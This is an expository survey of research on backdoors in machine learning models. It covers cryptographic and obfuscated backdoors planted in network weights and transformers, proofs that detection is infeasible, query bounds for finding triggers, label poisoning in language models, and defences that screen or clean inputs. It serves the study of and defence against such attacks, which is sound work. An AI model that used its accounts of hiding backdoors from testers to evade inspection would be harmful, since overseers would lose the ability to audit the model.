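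Bogdanov and colleagues also built a small demonstration network that turns 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothing into lists of numbers for comparison. A simple classifier using these numbers identifies the type of clothing correctly about 89% of the time, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. The network's first layer reduces 784 values to 256. The theorem guarantees nothing useful at that size, because 2^(784/256) is only about 8 and √(nm) is 448.

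In separate tests on single layers, Bogdanov and colleagues planted much stronger backdoors than the theorem covers and tried to find competing collisions with several standard algorithms. For 100 inputs and 10 outputs, the planted key gave an output of length 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the shortest output that three of the algorithms found had length 0.03. But backdoors this strong are not statistically undetectable. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test can find them, but leave the question open.

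### Why more clean samples do not help

All these proofs concern particular training methods. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, start from the detector instead and ask whether one detector could work against every attacker. Their attacker replaces a share γ of the N training examples with examples from another distribution, and an ordinary algorithm then trains the model. The detector has to decide whether this happened. They compare four types of detector, each with more information than the one before:

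| Type | What the detector receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The trained model and M clean samples |
| 1 | The training data and M clean samples |
| 2 | The training data and the exact distribution of clean data |
| 3 | The training data and the exact distributions of clean and backdoored data |

A buyer is in the position of a Type 0 detector. A Type 2 detector could train the model and draw the clean samples itself, so the buyer cannot do anything that a Type 2 detector cannot.

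Pichler and colleagues assume that the clean and backdoored distributions are very different, with a total variation distance of at least 1 − β. They then prove a no-free-lunch theorem. If the number of possible examples is infinite, every Type 2 detector has some combination of clean data and attack for which it does no better than guessing. If there are K possible examples, a detector can keep its error probability at or below α in every case only if

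N ≥ −L/2 + √(L²/4 + (βK − 1)L), with L = ln(1/(2α))

When K is large, this is close to √(βKL).

The square root comes from the same reasoning as the birthday problem. Suppose clean examples are equally likely to be any of the K possibilities, and the attacker draws from a secret, randomly chosen subset that contains a share β of them. Although the two distributions are very different, a list of draws from the subset looks just like a list of draws from the whole set until an example repeats. Repeats become likely only when N approaches the square root of βK.

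Pichler and colleagues calculate the bound for well-known datasets, with an error probability of 10% and β = 0.001:

| Dataset | Possible examples | Training examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Iris (flower measurements) | about 10⁶ | at least 10 |
| Heart Disease (patient records) | about 10¹³ | at least 10⁵ |
| Adult (census records) | about 10²² | at least 10⁹ |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 256⁷⁸⁴ | at least 10⁹⁴² |
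| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 256³⁰⁷² | at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ |

For MNIST, L is ln 5, or 1.61, and K is about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, which gives the 10⁹⁴² in the table. The real training set has 60,000 images. Reducing every pixel to black or white would still require 10¹¹⁶. Only Iris, with 150 flowers, has enough data to meet its bound of about 59.

The number of clean samples, M, does not appear in the formula. A Type 2 detector is given the exact clean distribution, which is as good as having infinitely many clean samples, but the bound still applies. It has no information about the attack. A Type 3 detector does, and if the attacker replaced every training example, it needs only one of them to reach an error probability of 0.05%. A larger N would help, but N is the size of the model's training set, which a buyer can't increase after delivery.

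The theorem is weaker than it seems from these enormous numbers, because it requires the detector to work for every possible clean distribution. Real photographs are a tiny fraction of possible images, and a detector for photographs doesn't need to work on random noise. The theorem also doesn't require the attacker's distribution to produce a useful backdoor. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can work in specific scenarios, and conclude that a detector has to rely on assumptions about the data or the attacker.

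For example, one detector reduces each training example to a single number and checks whether the numbers follow the expected distribution. An attacker who knows the formula can alter half of 150 examples in a way that changes the trained classifier's decisions but not the distribution. The detector did not flag the altered data (p = 0.24). Changing the formula would expose this attack, but the attacker could then adapt to the new one. The argument depends on the attacker controlling the examples themselves. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* reaches a different conclusion for attackers who can influence training only through the labels.

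### Hiding a backdoor by obfuscation

Another way to defeat white-box testers is to make the model unreadable. Indistinguishability obfuscation is a cryptographic technique for scrambling programs. If two programs are equally long and behave the same way, nobody can efficiently tell which of them a scrambled program came from. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues used this technique in 2024 to extend undetectable backdoors to a broader class of neural networks and to language models. Their method, according to Eggen and colleagues, converts the network into a circuit of logical operations, adds the backdoor and converts the result back into a network.

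Goldwasser and colleagues had considered obfuscation but thought its guarantees were too weak on their own to make a backdoor undetectable. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the later result requires even honest models to contain obfuscated circuits, and that the method is far too slow for practical use. A buyer could refuse any model that contains an obfuscated circuit, unless suppliers had a good reason to deliver models in that form.

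Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, also in 2024, built cryptographic functions into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind current language models. No efficient tester can activate the resulting backdoor, even with access to the weights. Eggen and colleagues note that this falls short of white-box undetectability, because a tester might still recognise that the model contains something unusual. Such a backdoor would defeat any detector that has to reconstruct a working trigger, but not necessarily one that looks for odd structure in the weights.

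### Do the proofs apply to real networks?

One objection is that these theorems cover models hardly anybody deploys. Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box results apply to networks with one hidden layer, whose random weights never change. In practice, developers train all or most of the layers of a deep network, which could disturb a pattern planted in the initial random numbers.

Bogdanov and colleagues allow any number of layers, but their first layer must also stay random. Ordinary networks also usually break the bi-Lipschitz condition. The ReLU function maps every negative number to zero, which can erase the distance between two points. Bogdanov and colleagues instead use a variant called leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small factor. With a factor of 0.01, each additional layer can reduce the guaranteed strength a hundredfold. A classifier with ten classes must also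 reduce its internal values to ten numbers, and any layer that outputs fewer numbers than it receives maps some distant points to the same place. The demonstration network therefore outputs lists of numbers for comparison rather than class labels. Only the third condition is easy to meet with real data, because pixels and text are already discrete.

Most of this objection doesn't apply to the signature construction, because it works with any classifier. So a buyer who can only query a model can't dismiss the proofs as artificial. For white-box testers, two papers from May 2026 address the gap between the theorems and ordinary trained networks.

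In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) add backdoors to already trained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. They hide a sparse change to the last layers under random noise and prove that detecting it is at least as hard as sparse PCA. On small photographs from CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded between 93.5% and 99.6% of the time. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 across nine combinations of network and dataset.

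The proof depends on what the tester compares the model with. A trained network has one fixed set of weights, so there is no natural distribution of honest models. Choudhary and colleagues therefore use the original weights with random noise added as the comparison. They argue that this is fair because a sound detector shouldn't reject a harmless model, and the noisy network gives the same answers as the original under a condition they state. Eggen and colleagues object that training doesn't normally produce such weights. A detector could flag the noise itself without contradicting the theorem, but it would also raise false alarms on harmless noisy models.

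A drop in accuracy may be another clue. The attack reduced clean accuracy by between 1.5 and about 8 percentage points, and a tester who knew what accuracy to expect could easily measure a drop of 8 points. The theorem guarantees only that the advantage of efficient tests shrinks towards zero as the layers grow, so it doesn't limit how well a test can do on a network of a given size.

A network that distinguishes two classes must already have internal directions that separate them. Eggen and colleagues strengthen one of these directions in a single layer, rather than adding noise or planting a random direction. They tested the attack on two common architectures, ResNet18 and a vision transformer, with photographs and medical images. In 16 combinations of network, dataset and pair of classes, the trigger worked between 85% and 100% of the time, and Neural Cleanse, a widely used trigger-inversion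 method, detected none of the backdoors.

They acknowledge that their claim of undetectability is partly a conjecture. The proof for random networks doesn't carry over to trained ones, because the planted direction isn't random and nobody has a mathematical description of the weights that training produces. They conjecture that for some settings no practical test can distinguish the tampered weights from clean ones, but they can't say which. Their claim also assumes that the tester has no clean version of the model and can't train one. In some experiments the tampering had a large effect on accuracy, with ResNet18's falling from 93% to 84% on one set of tissue images.

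The same experiments show that some of these backdoors add little. Eggen and colleagues also tried each trigger on the clean model. For one pair of blood cell types, the trigger worked 19% of the time on the clean ResNet18 and 96% on the tampered one. But when the goal was to make the vision transformer mistake cars for trucks, the rates were 91% and 95%, so an attacker who could optimise such a trigger against the clean model would gain little from the backdoor.

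## How many queries it takes to find an unknown trigger

Cryptographic backdoors are designed to defeat search, but most known attacks don't use cryptography. To find an ordinary trigger, a tester could use earlier answers to choose each new query instead of sampling at random. Three preprints from 2026, posted without peer review, prove limits on how many queries this can save. Most of these limits concern only the number of queries, so they apply even to a tester with unlimited computing time.

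### One working trigger among many candidates

Suppose a tester has a list of H candidate triggers, exactly one of which works. Each query tries one candidate and returns only yes or no. In the worst case, the search takes H − 1 queries, because after that many misses the one remaining candidate must be the trigger. Changing the order doesn't lower this worst case, since each "no" rules out only the candidate just tried. If the tester doesn't know whether any candidate works, ruling them all out takes H queries.

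Accepting some risk of failure only slightly reduces the number of queries needed. Hwang and Seok (2026) prove in *What Response Marginals Miss* that a tester who accepts a failure probability η still needs (1 − η)H − 1 queries, rounded up. The secret three-token string in the earlier example has 1.25 × 10¹⁴ candidates, so a 95% chance of finding it takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ queries. Random guessing takes 3.7 × 10¹⁴ for the same chance because it often repeats strings, so keeping a record of past guesses cuts the number of queries by a factor of three. Larger reductions require answers that give information about untried candidates, or queries that test many candidates at once.

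### Triggers that are rare in testing but common in use

In a February 2026 preprint, Srivastava studies how accurately a tester can estimate a model's risk in deployment. Let ε be the probability that an input from the test distribution activates the trigger, and let δ be the probability that an input in deployment does. L is the difference between the model's average loss on triggered inputs and on ordinary ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model fails on every triggered input and on no others, L is 1 and the failure rate in deployment is δ.

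A passive tester draws m random inputs from the test distribution. However the tester turns the results into an estimate, there is a model for which the average error is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

The proof compares a safe model with one that behaves identically except on triggered inputs. Their deployment risks differ by at least δL. With probability (1 − ε)^m, no test input contains the trigger, so both models give the same results. Suppose a coin toss decides which model the tester receives. When the results are the same, the tester's estimate falls on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two risks half the time, and is then off by at least δL/2. Multiplying the probability of 1/2 by the 1/2 in δL/2 gives the factor of 1/4.

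For example, suppose the trigger appears in one test input in a million and one deployment input in ten, and the model always fails when it appears. After 10,000 tests, the average error is still at least 2.5 percentage points. The tester will almost certainly have seen no failures and can correctly put an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate for the test distribution, but the rate in deployment is 10%.

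An adaptive tester may choose any input, including ones that would never come up in the test distribution. For this case, Srivastava scatters the triggers at random. A hash function gives every input a number between 0 and 1, and the inputs with a number below ε are the triggers. The numbers of any m inputs are independent, so past misses give no clue about where the triggers are. Each new query hits one with probability ε, however the tester chooses it, and m queries hit one with a probability of at most mε. If ε is one in 1,000, a 95% chance of a hit takes at least 950 queries, compared with 2,996 random ones in the earlier calculation. The average error is then at least

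(εL/4)(1 − mε)

This bound is much weaker than it looks, because it contains ε where the passive bound has δ. If ε is one in a million, the error it guarantees is at most a quarter of a millionth. A tester who assumed that the model had no trigger would be wrong by only about one in a million on average. As Srivastava states, triggers scattered at random are, on average, just as rare in deployment as in testing, and the construction can make them common in deployment only with a computational assumption, because someone then has to know where they are.

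Srivastava assumes that trapdoor one-way functions exist. These are easy to compute but hard to invert without a secret key. Using such a function f, Srivastava splits each input into two halves, x and π, and the trigger is present if f(π) = x. If both halves are random n-bit strings, this happens with probability 2⁻ⁿ. An attacker with the key can find a matching π for any x, so every input in deployment can carry the trigger.

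But the theorem requires that the tester cannot compute f. Otherwise the tester could pick any π, calculate f(π) and use the result as x, which gives a triggered input on the first attempt. Since the model has to compute f, a tester who can read the weights may be able to extract it. The signature scheme of Goldwasser and colleagues doesn't have this weakness.

Srivastava also gives a bound for white-box testers with a probe, a classifier that judges from the model's internal activations whether the trigger is present. To estimate the deployment risk to within s, with a probability of error of at most η, it is enough to have

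m ≥ 18 ln(12/η) / (γ²s²)

inputs from the deployment distribution and as many from the test distribution. Here γ is the share of triggered inputs that the probe flags, plus the share of ordinary inputs that it passes, minus 1. If both shares are 90%, s is five percentage points and η is 5%, this comes to about 62,000 inputs from each distribution.

The formula no longer includes the trigger's rarity in testing, but only because the tester now has inputs from deployment, including any that the attacker sends. The tester must also know how accurate the probe is, which normally requires examples of triggered inputs. A tester who had the deployment inputs and could recognise wrong answers wouldn't need a probe, since the average loss on about 740 of those inputs would be just as precise. An inspector who examines a model before use normally has neither the deployment inputs nor the triggered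 examples.

### Finding any trigger that works

Random scattering is the worst case for a tester, and real triggers are usually more regular. The tester also doesn't need to find the attacker's exact trigger. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026), another preprint, reports that patterns that look quite different from the planted trigger reliably activate the same backdoor. It also proves that backdoor training inevitably produces such alternatives.

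Hwang and Seok therefore count a search as successful if it returns any candidate trigger whose success rate on images from outside the target class is at least the threshold θ. They call this functional recovery. The tester knows the target class and the list of candidates, and every image sent to the model counts as a query.

Their baseline is a search without any cleverness. The tester draws n candidates at random, tries each on r fresh images, and returns one whose observed success rate reaches θ. Let ρ be the share of candidates that work, and suppose no candidate's true success rate is within t of the threshold. A failure probability of at most η then takes

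n = ln(2/η)/ρ candidates and r = ln(4n/η)/(2t²) images for each

If one in 1,000 candidate triggers works, t is 0.2 and η is 5%, the tester needs to test 3,689 candidates on 158 images each, for a total of 582,862 queries.

Much of this effort goes into measuring candidates that obviously fail. If working triggers succeed at least 90% of the time and the rest almost never do, testing each candidate on one image is enough to discard nearly all the useless ones, and the search takes around 5,000 queries. The tester still has to draw enough candidates to find one that works, so if only one in a million works rather than one in a thousand, the tester has to draw about a thousand times as many.

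### What wrong triggers reveal

To do better than this, a tester has to learn something from the candidate triggers that fail. A classifier's output often contains more information than whether the candidate worked. Suppose the attacker wants every triggered image classified as an aeroplane. A candidate that changes an image's classification from "cat" to "dog" has failed, but the change may still help the tester work out which trigger would succeed.

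Hwang and Seok show that the value of such answers can vary greatly between backdoors that otherwise look alike. They construct two families of models, FAST and SLOW. In the version with H = 24, each family has 24 models and the same 24 candidate triggers. Each model has exactly one working trigger, which no other model in its family shares. The tester has the complete table of answers for all 24 models but doesn't know which one they are testing.

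The difference between the families comes from sixteen of the models. In FAST, these models are numbered from 0 to 15 in binary. Four of the candidate triggers each reveal one digit of a model's number, with label 1 for a zero and label 2 for a one. Model 11 is 1011 in binary, so from the last digit to the first it returns 2, 2, 1, 2. After four queries, the tester knows which model it is and can look up its trigger without having seen the trigger work. The other eight models return different labels and need no more than four queries.

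In SLOW, for each corresponding query, one of the first eight models returns label 1 and the other seven return label 2. In the worst case, each answer therefore eliminates only one of these eight, and the search takes seven queries. The labels are reversed for the second eight models, so each label appears eight times across all sixteen, as in FAST.

With yes-or-no answers, every label except the target becomes "no" and both families take 23 queries. The gap grows quickly with the number of candidates:

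| Candidates | FAST, full labels | SLOW, full labels | Either family, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |
| 1,572,864 | 20 | 524,287 | 1,572,863 |

Every trigger has the same success rate in the two families. For every query, the same number of models return each label, so any single query is equally informative at the start. The families differ in how the answers combine. In FAST, each answer halves the possibilities left by the previous ones, whereas in SLOW the answers keep separating one model from the rest. So a tester who knows only the success rates and how often each label appears can't work out how long the search will take.

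The gap between FAST and SLOW remains even if the tester accepts some failures. In the largest case in the table, a tester who accepts a 50% chance of failure still needs at least 19 queries for FAST and 262,143 for SLOW. The result also doesn't depend on each model having a unique trigger. Hwang and Seok describe a variant in which every model has two working triggers and shares each with a neighbour. With 24 candidates, the search takes three queries for FAST, four for SLOW and eleven with yes-or-no answers.

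To check that real networks can behave like this, Hwang and Seok trained 168 backdoored ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, covering the three smaller cases. The candidate triggers were black-and-white patterns of 4 by 4 pixels in the bottom right corner. On one fixed image, every model gave the prescribed answer to every candidate, for a total of 6,048 answers. On 9,000 test images, the intended trigger worked at least 99.97% of the time in every model, and no other candidate reached 90%. Clean accuracy was at least 94.52%, compared with 95.09% for the clean model they started from.

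The calculated query budgets therefore hold exactly for these networks. But the researchers trained the networks to reproduce the tables, so the experiment shows that such backdoors are possible but doesn't show that ordinary attacks produce them. A real tester also doesn't have a table of every model the attacker might have built. Without one, the tester may be unable to interpret an output of "dog" when the attacker's target is "aeroplane".

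### When near misses help

A second experiment by Hwang and Seok is closer to what a tester would do. Each candidate trigger was a set of white pixels within an 8-by-8 square, which gives 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possibilities. The search changed one pixel at a time, used a simple statistical model to choose promising changes, and sometimes tried a new random candidate. Testing each candidate took 96 queries, so the limit of 32,768 queries allowed only 341 candidates.

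Even so, using yes-or-no answers, the search found a trigger with a success rate of at least 90% in 87% of runs on models with an ordinary BadNets-style backdoor. This is consistent with the H − 1 result because an incomplete trigger can work on some images. Sixty-four yes-or-no answers therefore add up to a score that rises as the candidate improves, and the search can use that score to find better candidates.

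The same search did far worse against attacks that train the model to ignore patterns close to the trigger. GRASP adds random noise to the trigger pixels of some training images and keeps their correct labels. A variant of another attack, BELT, removes one of the nine trigger pixels from some images and also keeps their correct labels. With the full budget, the search found a working trigger in 8% of runs on the GRASP models and in none on the BELT models.

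Full labels gave no consistent advantage over yes-or-no answers. At the same budget, the success rate with full labels was slightly higher for ordinary backdoors, at 89%, and slightly lower for GRASP, at 7.5%. The best possible search does at least as well with full labels, since it can ignore the extra information, but a particular search may use that information badly. These success rates are also not an independent test, because Hwang and Seok used the same models while developing the search.

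### Noisy answers

If a trigger works only some of the time, a normal response to a query is weaker evidence that the tested input is not the trigger. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, a preprint by Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), calculates how many more queries a tester then needs. It covers agents trained by reinforcement learning, which choose an action in each situation they meet. The tester has M candidate situations, any one of which could be the trigger. Each query returns one action, drawn at random from a distribution p₀ in ordinary situations and from a different distribution p₁ in the trigger situation.

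The information per answer is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

β = Σ p₀ ln(p₀/p₁), summed over the possible actions

Shihab and colleagues prove that a test needs on the order of M/β queries to tell an agent with one hidden trigger from an agent with none, even if the tester chooses each query after seeing the previous answers. Here β is the average amount by which one answer from an ordinary situation shifts the log odds against that situation being the trigger.

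Each query gives information only about the situation it tries. With n queries and M candidate situations, each candidate gets n/M queries on average, which provide an average of nβ/M units of information per candidate. The tester doesn't know which candidate matters, so this average has to be large enough for a reliable decision. The proof shows that for the false-alarm and miss rates to add up to at most one third, n must be at least 8M/(9β).

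Small changes in behaviour take many queries to find. Suppose there are 1,024 candidate situations, and the agent normally turns left half the time. If it turns left 70% of the time in the trigger situation, a tester needs at least about 10,400 queries. If it turns left 54% of the time, the tester needs at least about 284,000. For small changes, β is proportional to the square of the change, so halving the change quadruples the number of queries needed.

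For a backdoor whose bad behaviour never appears without the trigger, β is −ln(1 − a), where a is the attack success rate. This gives 2.3 for a success rate of 90% and 0.22 for 20%. An attacker can therefore make the search about ten times as long by accepting a success rate of 20% instead of 90%.

Older work on a closely related problem supports the M/β rule. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions*, consider n yes-or-no items and a tester who wants to know whether any of them is a "yes". Each reading is wrong with a known probability p below one half. When the accepted error probability η is very small, the tester needs about

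n ln(1/η) / D queries on average, with D = (1 − 2p) ln((1 − p)/p)

This many queries are necessary and sufficient. When η is 1%, that is about 2.6 queries per item if one answer in ten is wrong, and 57 if four in ten are. *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* (2023) adds that the total can't fall below a fixed multiple of the number of items, however reliable the answers are.

Zhu and colleagues also give a method that needs only the minimum number of queries. The tester first reads each item repeatedly until fairly sure of its value, then rechecks only the few that look like a "yes". Shihab and colleagues assume that a simple scan needs extra queries, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of M, to limit false alarms across so many candidates. The two-stage method avoids that factor when errors are symmetric.

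### When a large number of possibilities is easy to search

All of these budgets are proportional to the number of candidates because each query tests only one. Shihab and colleagues also analyse queries that can say something about several candidates. Suppose that, in any given situation, at most b of the M possible agents would do something unusual. Even if the answers contain no noise, identifying the agent with probability 1 − η takes at least

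((1 − η)M − 1)/b

queries. With 1,024 agents that each behave unusually in a different place, b is 1 and a 90% chance of success takes 921 queries.

The search can be very short if, in every situation, many of the possible agents would act differently from the others. For example, an agent might walk from one corner of an 8-by-8 grid to the opposite corner by any of 3,432 shortest paths. The tester asks which way the agent goes at the start, moves one step in that direction and asks again. Half of the possible agents go right at the start and half go down, so the first answer rules out 1,716 of them. Fourteen queries identify the whole path.

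The same principle can shorten a search for a secret phrase. If the trigger works anywhere in a text, one long prompt tests many strings at once, as in the earlier three-token example. Once a prompt triggers the bad behaviour, the tester can find the phrase by cutting the text down step by step. An attacker can prevent this grouping by making the trigger work only at the end of a prompt.

How much a query reveals also depends on what the tester can see. If the model returns class probabilities, which DeBackdoor uses, one image can show whether a small change to the trigger improved it. A tester who has the weights can calculate the effect of every pixel on the output at once, and can run as many queries as computing time allows. But Wurm's result on patch triggers implies that the computation can still be intractable in the worst case.

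An ordinary backdoor is therefore much easier to find than the size of the candidate list suggests, mainly because incomplete triggers partly work. An attacker can stop incomplete triggers from working, but only with more control over training. In Hwang and Seok's experiment, the BELT variant used 3,000 correctly labelled images with incomplete triggers, in addition to the 3,000 poisoned images that the ordinary backdoor needed.

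## Whether it matters how the defect was planted

Most of the cryptographic backdoors need an attacker who can edit the weights or pick the random numbers used in training. Many people who might want to corrupt a model can only tamper with the training data, for example by posting text on a website that a developer later scrapes, or by mislabeling examples while working for a data contractor. The impossibility proofs mostly don't cover attackers this weak, and a recent proof suggests that such attackers can't use cryptography to hide a trigger rule.

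### Planting a rule through labels

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Masahiro Kaneko studies backdoors that an attacker plants only through labelled training data. Let V be the trigger rule, with V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker chooses a distribution D, which may depend on V, draws m inputs from it and labels each one according to V. The attacker may even run the training, but this labelled sample S is the only part of it that may depend on V, which rules out choosing the architecture, starting weights or random numbers to suit the trigger.

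Kaneko's main lemma states that any such procedure that successfully plants V has also learned V. Let B(M, x) be 1 if the model M gives the attacker's output on x, and define

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

Suppose the backdoor fails on a share ε₁ of triggers and fires on a share ε₀ of other inputs. Then h is wrong about whether an input is a trigger with probability

ε₁ P(V = 1) + ε₀ P(V = 0) ≤ max(ε₀, ε₁)

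Both shares are small for a backdoor that works reliably and is otherwise inactive, so h is an accurate trigger classifier. Since h depends on V only through the labelled examples, a defender with m labelled examples from D can run the same procedure and get an equally good classifier.

If ordinary training can learn a backdoor's rule, the defender can learn it too, from no more examples than the attacker used. Poisoned labels can't plant a rule that is too hard for any efficient learner, as a cryptographic rule would have to be. A secret key doesn't change this, because a white-box defender can read a key that arrives with the input, and a key in the weights can only have got there through the labels.

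Kaneko tested the lemma on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and a list was a trigger if

(w₁x₁ + … + w₁₆x₁₆) mod 1,024 ≥ 512

for secret coefficients w. In the easy version, w picks out one position, so the rule only checks whether the number there is at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 coefficients are random, and finding them is a small instance of a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. The attacker fine-tuned each model to give a fixed answer to triggers. The defender fine-tuned another copy of the original model to recognise triggers, using the same number of examples. With 10,000 triggers each, they reached these accuracies, where guessing gives 50%:

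| Trigger rule | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| 16 secret coefficients | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly but did no better than chance on new ones, so they had only memorised the examples. Lists of 16 numbers are too short for real cryptographic security, so the experiment shows that fine-tuning fails on such a rule, but not that every efficient learner would. Kaneko also tried three published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attacker's average accuracy was between 79% and 90%, and the defender's was within two percentage points of the attacker's for each attack.

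All of this assumes that the defender has labelled triggers. Kaneko acknowledges that white-box access doesn't supply them, and suggests getting them from red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) or from analysing a past attack. In the experiment with number lists, half the inputs were triggers. If only one logged input in a million is a trigger, a defender has to go through about a billion inputs to collect 1,000 of them.

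In another experiment, the trigger was a set of phrases that all had to appear, and the defender used PICCOLO, the trigger-inversion method from TrojAI, to find likely triggers. For one or two phrases, this worked as well as having the true labels. For three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and for ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search was also given the attacker's target output, which an inspector normally wouldn't know.

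Because the lemma requires trigger examples, it is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem of Pichler and colleagues, whose attacker also works through the training data. Their detector has to decide whether anybody tampered with the data without knowing anything about the attack, whereas Kaneko's defender starts with labelled examples of it. The lemma is therefore more useful for blocking further attacks after an incident than for inspecting a model beforehand. Even then, "the same procedure" could mean retraining a large language model from scratch, although fine-tuning was enough in the experiments.

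### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the attacker far more power. Their attacker chooses the model's function directly, but the defender gets a specific input to judge. They describe this as a game:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs D and an original yes/no function f from a class F.
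2. Chance picks a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with x*. The defender can read the whole function and has to say which case it is.

If the attacker could choose the trigger, the defender could only guess whether a function had a backdoor. The attacker could take any two functions that differ on a single input and call either one the original, and examining the functions would not show which one that was.

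How well the defender can do depends on the VC dimension of F, which is the size d of the largest set of inputs that functions in F can label in all 2^d possible ways. For example, rules of the form "accept x if it is at least t" have a VC dimension of 1. Such a rule can accept or reject any single number, but it can't accept the smaller of two numbers and reject the larger. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters, according to *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a summary by the Alignment Research Center, where the four researchers did this work.

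If computing time is unlimited, the defender's best chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. Defence therefore works if the backdoor affects a share of inputs much smaller than 1/d.

The defender runs the suspect function on about m random inputs, learns a new function from the answers, and uses it to predict the answer on the given input. The defender repeats this with new samples and raises an alarm if most of the predictions disagree with the suspect function's answer. The best general learning method has an error rate of at most d/m, so m must be much larger than d. The samples must also usually miss the inputs that the attacker changed, which limits how large m can be. With m at about 1/(5ε), each sample misses all of them at least 80% of the time, and the majority vote compensates for the samples that don't. Both conditions can hold only if d is much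 smaller than 1/ε.

If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, each vote uses about 200,000 random inputs, and with enough votes the defender wins at least 98.5% of the time. The defence fails when ε reaches about 1/d, because the attacker can take d inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way and flip the label of one. The result is another function in F, which the defender has no more reason to suspect than the original.

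This defence works best against rare triggers, which are the hardest for random testing to find. A function with one odd answer in a million is unusual for a class with a small VC dimension, so a freshly learned function is unlikely to repeat the odd answer. But for a model with 7 billion parameters, the same calculation guarantees a 90% chance of winning only if the backdoor affects fewer than about one input in a trillion, and each vote would need around 200 billion inputs. False alarms are also a problem, because ordinary inputs vastly outnumber triggers in real use. In the example with d = 1,000, the proof allows false alarms on up to 1% of ordinary inputs, or 10,000 in every million.

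The general learning method also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for every efficiently learnable class of functions, and for decision trees they find one that is faster than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes/no questions, and each branch ends in an answer. The defender checks how many questions the tree asked about the given input. A backdoor that affects very few inputs has to be at the end of a long branch, and random inputs rarely get that far. In a tree with 1,000 branches, at most about one in a million uniformly random inputs reaches the end of a branch with 30 or more questions.

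For general circuits of moderate size, which are about as expressive as neural networks, efficient defence is impossible if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. After x* is chosen at random, the attacker alters the key so that it no longer determines the output at x*, writes the wrong output for x* into the circuit, and obfuscates the result. An efficient defender can't tell that the circuit treats x* differently, and the wrong output looks as random as the right one would. The original and backdoored functions differ on only one input out of 2ⁿ, so a defender with unlimited time would almost always win. An efficient defender who had the original key would also almost always win, and the Alignment Research Center takes this as a sign that information about how a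 model was trained could help even against obfuscation.

These defences screen inputs while the model is in use. They don't certify the model, since a pass means only that one input is probably not the trigger. Christiano and colleagues chose this setting because inspecting a model without any input can be impossible. Assuming a random trigger also favours the defender, since a real attacker may well have a particular phrase in mind.

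### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proposes removing a backdoor without trying to detect it. The paper compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. The method needs only black-box access to the model.

Suppose the correct values are close to a linear function of n variables, and a buyer wants a prediction for an input x* that an attacker may have chosen. The method picks two random points on a line through x*, each uniformly distributed over all possible inputs when taken by itself. It evaluates the suspect model at both points and extends the straight line through the two values to x*. It repeats this several times and takes the median. The attacker may have corrupted the model's values at x* and everywhere near it, but the random points are usually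 far away, and a model that is accurate on average is accurate at most of them.

For every x*, the result is then within a margin δ of a clean value that doesn't depend on the suspect model, with a negligible chance of failure. The buyer doesn't have to trust the model, because ordinary random testing can confirm that it is accurate on average. That test alone doesn't protect against inputs an attacker chooses, but combined with an assumption about the true function, it gives a guarantee for every input.

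The amount of testing needed depends on what the buyer can assume. In this table, s is a security parameter, and the chance of failure falls faster than any power of 1/s.

| Correct values are close to | Queries to the suspect model | Growth in error |
|---|---|---|
| A linear function of n variables | O(s) per prediction | 20n |
| A polynomial of degree d | O(ds) per prediction | O(nd²)^d |
| A Fourier-heavy function | Polynomial in n and s, once | Constant factor |

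The first two methods need no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't depend on n. Their main drawback is that they magnify the suspect model's error. With 1,000 variables, a buyer who wants every linear prediction to be correct to within 1 unit needs a suspect model that is correct to within 0.00005 on most inputs. With 100 variables and a polynomial of degree 3, the error could grow by a factor of about 700 million, ignoring constants. If the noise in the true values is harmless, a refined linear method slightly reduces this growth and stops the attacker from shifting the average prediction, but it needs some labelled data.

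Fourier-heavy functions take yes/no inputs and are sums of parity terms, none of them very small. A parity term depends only on whether the number of "yes" values among certain inputs is odd or even. Shallow decision trees and rules that use only a few inputs are Fourier-heavy. The method queries the suspect model to find which terms matter, then measures the size of each from fresh, honestly labelled data. This produces a complete clean model, whereas the other two methods clean one prediction at a time.

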